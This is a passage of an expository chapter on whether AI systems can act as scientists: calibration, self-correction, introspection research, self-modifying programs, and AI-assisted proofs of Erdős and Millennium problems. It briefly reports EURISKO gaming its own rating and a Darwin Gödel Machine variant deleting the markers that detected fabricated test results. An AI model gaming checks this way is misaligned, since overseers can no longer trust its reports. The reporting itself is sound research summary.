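Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues got much better results from larger models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities their largest model gave its answers were close to how often those answers were correct. For open questions, they asked the model for an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and did so better when the prompt also showed other answers the model had produced.

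The researchers also trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would get the answer right, which tests the second ability on the list, noticing what one does not know. The predicted chance rose when they added a document that contained relevant information, as it should. To check whether the model had merely learned which questions are hard for everyone, they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. But a predictor trained on trivia was poorly calibrated on mathematics and code, which is a serious weakness for science because the important questions there are often unlike any the system has encountered before.

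Most recent studies ask the model to state its confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, which stated an average confidence of 88% but answered only 79% of questions correctly. Like people, the models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One explanation is that stated confidence is noisy, so it follows difficulty only loosely and falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder.

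Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty without changing the task by asking the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age. The models also estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole task, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six others. The newest models date from 2025.

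In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models. On a simple chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time, which looks like excellent calibration. On harder questions about financial documents, it was still about 98% confident but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated on the documents. Sánchez works alone at a company and used only 41 document questions, and he reports that several of his conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

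His experiment also bears on whether a model can tell when it hasn't found enough information. In one condition, he mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones and limited the search. In 55% of cases, Fable 5 was still searching when it reached the limit and had to answer. Of the answers it gave freely, 87% were correct, compared with 72% of the forced ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 88% and 44%, so reaching the limit was a good sign that its answer might be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached the limit, and about a third of its answers were wrong.

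A model's stated confidence also depends on how a researcher asks for it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), an interpretability study, tested a model on questions where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to pick a number. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces some overconfidence to particular phrases in a model's reasoning. Suppressing those phrases improved calibration.

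Training can also improve how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Afterwards the model was still wrong about as often, but it expressed low confidence in most of its errors. The paper concludes that the information was already inside the model and that training improved how the model put it into words. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to state the same few confidence levels, which leaves such training little variety to reward. Teaching the model a wider range first, with targets taken from its own repeated attempts, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. These benchmarks come with answers, so a laboratory would have to build up its own record of predictions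 and outcomes to train a model this way.

### Finding one's own mistakes

Asking a model to check its answers can make them less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier researchers who reported gains had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4 reached 97.5% with that help, but a scientist working on an unsolved problem doesn't have the correct answer to provide.

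Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer does not give the right one in the first place. One reply is that checking can be easier than solving. For example, it is faster to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to find the two factors of 8,633. But this only helps if the model can tell a good step from a bad one, which Huang and colleagues think the models of 2023 could not do reliably.

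*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct the same error when it is planted in the user's message and when it is planted in their own unfinished reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training corrected the error 64.5% less often on average when it appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which mostly show finished answers and almost never show someone correcting a mistake halfway through. Further training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the gap by 76%.

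The models could recognise the errors he planted. But when he took errors that models had made and had not caught on their own, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case a reminder to check would not have helped.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that eight reasoning models rarely corrected wrong answers to mathematics problems by reflecting, even though such models learn from text full of second thoughts. It counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard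 ones.

Kang and colleagues' definition leaves out corrections a model makes before its first answer, so they may underestimate how much models correct themselves. They also found that models trained on examples with more reflection gained about four points, nearly all from better first answers.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, mostly repeated their earlier reasoning when they verified an answer. Models often detected a contradiction and started again without identifying its cause, so they risked making the same mistake. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied had a similar weakness. Outside checks, such as a proof checker or an experiment, can partly make up for this.

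Another approach uses the model's uncertainty to decide how much reasoning to do. CLIO, a Microsoft program that Cheng, Broadbent and Chappell (2025) describe in *Cognitive Loop via In-Situ Optimization*, accepts a line of reasoning once the model's confidence in it passes a threshold. Otherwise it splits the problem into several branches and runs itself on each one, down to a maximum depth. The limit is necessary because without it the program kept exploring and ended up with wrong answers.

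On 152 difficult questions in biology and medicine, GPT-4.1 scored 8.55% alone and 22.37% with CLIO. Newer models do much better on such questions, so only the improvement matters here. Of the 13.8-point improvement, 7.9 points came from combining several complete runs, which is closer to getting a second opinion than to self-examination. In the cases that Cheng and colleagues plotted, uncertainty fell over time when the answer was right and rose when it was wrong. CLIO could therefore alert a scientist when its answer may be wrong. Without intervention, it gave an answer even when its uncertainty was still rising.

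### Self-knowledge and self-description

A scientist might ask a model why it rejected a hypothesis. The model will produce a fluent reply, because its training text is full of people giving reasons, but the reply need not describe what happened inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a model's report about itself as introspection:

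1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
3. The model has not simply inferred the state by reading its own output.
4. The model represents the state as a state of its own, and does not just blurt out its content.

A model that correctly calls itself a neural network meets only the first condition if it learned the sentence in training.

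To test the second and third, Lindsey changed the model's internal state and asked about it. He recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted those for ordinary text. The difference represented the concept "all caps". He then added it to the model's activations during a conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unusual pattern that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

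Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reports that Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected thoughts in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Anthropic first announced the work in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). Lindsey says that failure remains the norm and warns that the models embellish their reports. For example, Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", which the experiment cannot confirm.

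In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model said the word was intentional. So the model was consulting its internal state, but tampering with that state could make it claim a word it had not chosen.

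Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection test on two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). The models often detected an anomaly without identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Under one setting of the injection, it also produced claims of feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a well-known account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible story about it.

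*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) partly explains how the detection works. Some features inside the model respond to the injection and switch off others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". In the main tests, the finished models never reported an injection when there was none, but one of them had done so in 42.3% of trials before its later training. When the researchers removed the internal signal for refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. Developers had apparently trained the model to deny having thoughts, so its denials, like some of its claims, were unreliable.

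Anthropic's researchers then asked which internal states a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, the J-space, that a model can put into words. If the pattern for "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The patterns also carry intermediate steps of reasoning that the model does not write down. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, when the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities.

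The idea comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They questioned the Anthropic team over several weeks, and the team changed its report partly in response.

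The finding matters for an artificial scientist mainly because most of the processing takes place outside the J-space. If a habit of fluent recall biases a model towards a popular hypothesis, the model may be unable to report the bias. This is less of a problem for calibration, because a laboratory can compare stated confidence with results, and a system can learn from the comparison without knowing anything about its own workings.

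### Programs that revise their own methods

EURISKO was an early attempt at the fourth ability. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had already written AM, a 1976 program that started with about a hundred mathematical concepts and some 250 heuristics. AM built new concepts, such as prime numbers, from old ones. It then slowed down because its heuristics suited the simple concepts it had started with, and it could not write new heuristics for the concepts it had reached.

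In EURISKO, Lenat therefore stored the heuristics in the same form as the concepts, so that a heuristic could work on other heuristics or on itself. One heuristic was, roughly, to try a more specialised version of anything that is occasionally useful but usually not. The program could apply this to a mathematical operation, a ship in a war game or a rule for finding new operations.

EURISKO's best-known success came in a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget. The program won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Lenat ran it overnight and discarded the poor results in the morning. He credited about 60% of the victory to himself and 40% to the program.

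The program also created a heuristic that exploited its rating system. The heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating, but Lenat found that it only added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic discovered something valuable. He eventually had to prevent the program from changing a small part of its own code.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained the limits of both programs in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM's mathematical concepts were short pieces of Lisp code, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much more code, and small changes usually ruined them. A better language for heuristics helped, but someone had to design it. Lenat concluded that the programs lacked ordinary background knowledge and spent most of the rest of his career putting such knowledge into a database called Cyc. Language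 models now have a great deal of this knowledge, so that obstacle is much smaller than it was in 1984.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would avoid bad changes by requiring a proof. The machine starts with a program for its task and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and goal. Part of the program searches for a proof that switching to a new program would bring more expected success than keeping the old one and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the proof search. Schmidhuber shows that each switch is the best choice available if the axioms are true, because the comparison already accounts for better programs the machine might find by waiting.

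A Gödel machine changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help, and such proofs are hard to find in science. To prove that a new way of choosing experiments will find better battery materials, the machine would need axioms about materials that nobody has discovered yet. Without a proof, it can't make the change, even if the change would help. More than twenty years after the idea was proposed, nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in any important way.

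The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) tests changes to its own code instead of requiring proof that they help. An agent edits the code around a fixed language model, tries each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of the versions that work. Its score on a benchmark of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate trial, the researchers wanted the agent to stop making up results for tests it had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect made-up results. EURISKO, an earlier self-revising program, had also changed its scoring instead of doing the work, forty years before.

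### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems forbid

Schmidhuber named his machine after Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems are often thought to rule out machines that understand themselves. The theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and can express basic arithmetic, it can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. It also cannot prove its own consistency.

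A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes the limit on self-trust more precise. If a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it already proves P. The derivation takes six steps:

1. Gödel's method supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true".
2. Suppose that L is provable. The system can verify that fact and combine it with L itself, so P is provable too.
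3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
4. That is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. It can check this proof, so it also proves that L is provable.
6. From steps 3 and 5 it follows that P is true, so the system has proved P.

Löb's theorem implies Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Such a system cannot prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. Because 0 = 1 is false, that statement is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent.

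*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a problem for machines that rewrite themselves. An agent may want to hand over to a successor that will act only when it has proved an action safe. To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem allows this only for actions that the agent can already prove safe itself. The agent could choose a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. A Gödel machine could face the same problem when it considers rewriting its own proof search.

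A machine that cannot prove its own consistency can still prove that a faster routine gives the same output as the old one, or that a particular program never divides by zero. It can also count how often its past conclusions survived testing and trust itself accordingly, which is how people come to trust an instrument or a colleague. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that does something similar in mathematics. It gives probabilities to statements it has not yet proved, and in the long run it learns to trust its own later judgements. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it shows that a reasoner can have well-founded confidence in itself without proving its own consistency.

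### Whether human insight exceeds any machine's

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds to be more than machines. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can establish.
2. The mathematician is consistent, so F is consistent.
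3. Gödel's sentence for F, which in effect states that F does not prove it, is then true, and F cannot prove it.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Hilary Putnam had already found the gap at step 4. The mathematician can establish only that if F is consistent, then the Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and a system that captured a whole mathematical mind would be so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was consistent by looking at it.

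Step 2 is also doubtful. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, based arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. People find and repair such mistakes, but a machine could do the same.

Penrose offered another version in 1994 to avoid Putnam's objection. Suppose I know that I am the formal system F and that my reasoning is sound. Then I can conclude that F is sound, and therefore that a certain Gödel sentence is true, which F could not have concluded. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that I know my own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem creates a problem for any reasoner that claims this about itself, whether or not it is a machine. The argument therefore gives no more reason to reject the idea that people are machines than to reject the idea that they can be certain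 of their own soundness.

A weaker conclusion, which Paul Benacerraf argued for in 1967, still holds: if I am a machine, I may be unable to find out which one. Gödel thought that a machine might match human mathematical intuition without anyone being able to prove that it did. This would not stop an artificial scientist from working, just as human scientists can work without understanding their own neurons.

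Penrose concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he expected to find it in a future theory of quantum gravity. No experiment has found such a process. Even if one did, his argument would apply only to a machine that never asserts anything false. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that the theorems do not limit a machine that does not claim to be infallible. An artificial scientist of the kind King describes makes no such claim, because it assigns only probabilities to its hypotheses.

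## Using reference works, software and proof checkers

Language models often miss their own mistakes, but an agent can look up facts, use a computer for arithmetic and have its conclusions checked externally. According to premise 4 of the argument, such tools supply what reasoning alone lacks. Mathematics provides the best evidence for this, because a computer can check a proof quickly and almost without error.

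### One turn of the tool cycle

The program that runs an agent's loop also connects the model to its tools. Suppose an agent is helping the battery group, which has now measured two pellets of the new ceramic, each 1 cm² in area. The 0.1 cm thick pellet has a resistance of 15 ohms, and the 0.2 cm thick one has 25 ohms. Conductivity is thickness divided by the product of resistance and area, which gives 6.7 millisiemens per centimetre for the thin pellet and 8.0 for the thick one. The two values would be equal if all the measured resistance came from the crystal.

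1. The model writes a request. The program has given it a list of tools and the format for calling each one, and the model uses the format for a literature search on why thickness might affect a reading.
2. The program recognises the format, pauses the model and runs the search.
3. The program adds the results to the model's context, the text that the model processes before it produces the next word. One result explains that the contacts between the electrodes and the pellet add a fixed resistance.
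4. The model revises its plan. It had been about to dismiss the high conductivity as an artefact, but now it proposes to separate the effect of the contacts from that of the crystal.

On the next turn, the model writes a program that fits a straight line to the two resistances. The extra 0.1 cm adds 10 ohms, so the crystal conducts at 10 millisiemens per centimetre and the contacts add 5 ohms. But a straight line fits any two points, so the model requests a third pellet to test the fit. This one is 0.3 cm thick and should measure 35 ohms.

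None of this changes the network. The new information is in the context and disappears with it unless the program keeps a record. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often fail at the fourth step.

| Tool | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine or database | Missing facts, including those published after training | The source is wrong, or the search misses the right one |
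| Calculator | Slips in arithmetic | The model enters the wrong formula |
| Program or simulation | Computations too long to write out in words | The code runs but represents the wrong problem |
| Proof checker or test suite | Claims that nobody has checked | The statement or test is not the intended one |

Chemists built two of the first such agents in 2023, both using GPT-4. One of them, ChemCrow, had 18 tools, including a literature search and a planner for chemical reactions. It planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and a robotic laboratory made them. Its developers also used GPT-4 to grade answers, but the grades did not distinguish ChemCrow's answers from GPT-4's own wrong ones, whereas human chemists clearly preferred ChemCrow's.

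The other agent, Coscientist, could search the internet and technical manuals, run code and operate laboratory equipment, as King describes. In one experiment, it got the name of a command wrong in a program for a device that heats and shakes samples. It looked up the command in the manual, corrected the program and carried out the reaction.

### Discoveries already in print

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that two known facts can together yield an unknown one. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood. Swanson connected the two findings, which no paper had done, and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's was not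 caused by another disease. This counts against Bisht and colleagues' objection that retrieval adds nothing to existing knowledge. King concludes that hypotheses can lie unnoticed in the literature because nobody can read all of it.

A machine can read far more than a person, but then it has too many connections to choose from. If a disease has 100 known features and the literature links each one to 100 substances, there are 10,000 chains like Swanson's, and most of them are worthless. A language model can discard many of the absurd ones, but the rest still need a trial.

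IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how GPT-6.2 Astra helped the historian Mark Humphries identify who drew an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, now at Yale. The sketchbook shows a journey from Montreal to Fort William, a route many people travelled. The model named a French aristocrat as the likely artist and found his travel journal, which a doctoral dissertation had cited in 2014. Humphries then confirmed the match from the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey.

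Finding an existing solution can also be mistaken for discovering a new one. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only means that he does not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had missed. The search was still useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao regarded literature search as the most immediate use of AI in his field.

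Even a proof that a model works out for itself may not be new. GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026. One of these problems, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

### What a cheap verifier changes

A search returns text that the model still has to judge, whereas a verifier returns a verdict. A cheap verifier lets a system that is usually wrong solve hard problems by trying many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

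chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A perfect verifier can pick out a correct answer automatically, so nobody has to search through all 300 attempts for it.

Suppose the verifier wrongly passes 5% of bad answers. Of 300 attempts, about 3 are right and 297 are wrong, and about 15 of the wrong ones pass. The scientist receives about 18 approved answers, of which only about 3 are true. Making more attempts does not improve the ratio, since 3,000 attempts would yield about 30 true answers and 149 false ones. Adding a second verifier that also passes 5% of bad answers does improve it if the two make their mistakes independently, because on average fewer than one of the 297 wrong answers passes both.

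The attempts may not be independent either. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so 300 attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts won't help.

Google DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems shows how unreliable results can be when the verifier is weak. A model worked through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and an AI system screened its answers in ordinary language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that experts then judged 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% (13) "meaningfully correct". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include solutions the model found in the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open.

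Some verifiers return a score instead of a yes or no. Google's Empirical Research Assistant (ERA) uses such scores to write scientific software. A language model changes a program, the system runs the new version on data and scores it, and a search procedure decides which version to develop next. In a 2025 preprint, its developers reported that it had produced 40 methods for analysing data from single cells that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard, and 14 models that predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

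*The AI scientist arrives* (Ying, 2026) counts ERA's *Nature* paper among three landmark papers of 2026, but lists silent errors and failures to reproduce results among the persistent limits of such systems. ERA needs a task that can be scored, and a method can score highly without revealing anything about cells.

### Algorithms and Erdős problems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better algorithms and mathematical constructions in a similar way. A person supplies a starting program and another that scores candidates. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions as examples for the next round.

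AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can split a large matrix into blocks and use the same scheme at every level. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the formulas. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

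AlphaEvolve's scoring works when a single construction answers the question. A general theorem needs a proof, which a computer can check if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that a large outer layer translates what a person or a model has written into a minimal logical language, and then a small core, the kernel, checks every step. A mistake in the outer layer does no harm if the kernel is sound. Almost no wrong proofs pass, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts with little risk of accepting one.

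In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously. A volunteer who often finds earlier solutions found none for this problem. However, the problem was minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a better-known Erdős question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

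In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, language models working with Lean solved nine open Erdős problems. Two of them had been open for 56 years, IO+ reports. One of DeepMind's systems, AlphaProof Nexus, receives a Lean file in which it can edit only marked regions, so it cannot make a theorem easier by rewriting it. In one evaluation it cost up to $100 per problem, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026).

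*h1* (2026) compares another prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems, using 16 attempts at each problem and different budgets per attempt. On problem 125, every attempt hit Lean's time limit, so more attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped.

A count of solved problems is hard to interpret without the number attempted. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives AI systems a fixed budget for the 68 problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set, and by September 2026 they had solved two.

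### The Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. Between September and November, AI systems contributed to claims on three of the remaining six.

On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that, under the equations for fluid flow, a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit, in a finite time. Roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that another model then spent 17 hours writing a Lean version of the proof.

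OpenAI had started after hearing rumours about work on a related problem by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The two alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

Mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Lean version later turned out to differ from the written one. Anders Hansen, one of the mathematicians who found the mismatch, thinks the code does solve the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result, with no external force on the fluid. As of 25 November, no outsider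 had reported checking it, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate it depends on.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give a success rate, because a group can cover several problems and the unpublished results aren't counted.

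The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another claimed proof rules out certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which would be a step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

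By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worries about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The prompts could show how much help the model had, but OpenAI did not publish them. Several mathematicians suspect that the model sets its own problems, because some of the questions are so specialised that they doubt anyone at the company thought of them.

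Later that month OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang-Mills theory. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the problem is to prove that it is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model addressed only the soundness.

The company asked five outside physicists to assess the result. On 10 November they confirmed that the Lean statement corresponds to the problem and published about a million lines of code. They did not publish the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban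 would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap.

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the seven problems. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how much the count of prime numbers differs from a standard estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Computers have confirmed this for trillions of zeros, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could never prove the hypothesis.

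On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. In an accompanying note, he writes that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me". According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

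The result surprised many people. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, skilled forecasters had put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%. Hours after the result, mathematicians also learned of a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had not used AI, and they are still checking it. If it is correct, people could solve the problem without AI, but Claude's contribution to the Lean proof would be just as large.

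### What a checked proof leaves open

Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean at Imperial College London, published four questions on 12 November for anyone who claims to have checked a proof in Lean:

1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions in the proof's favour. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

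Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of that theorem. A bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in another that someone else wrote in another language, so such checkers come close to the independent verifiers in the calculation above. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof have also been proved, assuming set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

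People need to check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because Lean cannot. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 gives 0. This makes the formula a − b + b = a false for a = 3 and b = 5, because the left side equals 5. A conjecture with a mistake like this may be trivially true, and a model could prove it without addressing the real problem. The risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis because the definition fits on one line. A statement in physics may depend on many definitions, which is why OpenAI's five physicists concentrated on checking the statement.

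A valid Lean proof also does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have trusted the false argument.

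They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper needs four additional derivatives of a function to control the result, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and his co-authors say the paper needs the same review as any other, not that it is wrong. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding which programs will ever stop. That result covers the worst cases, so it does not rule out reliable translation of ordinary papers.

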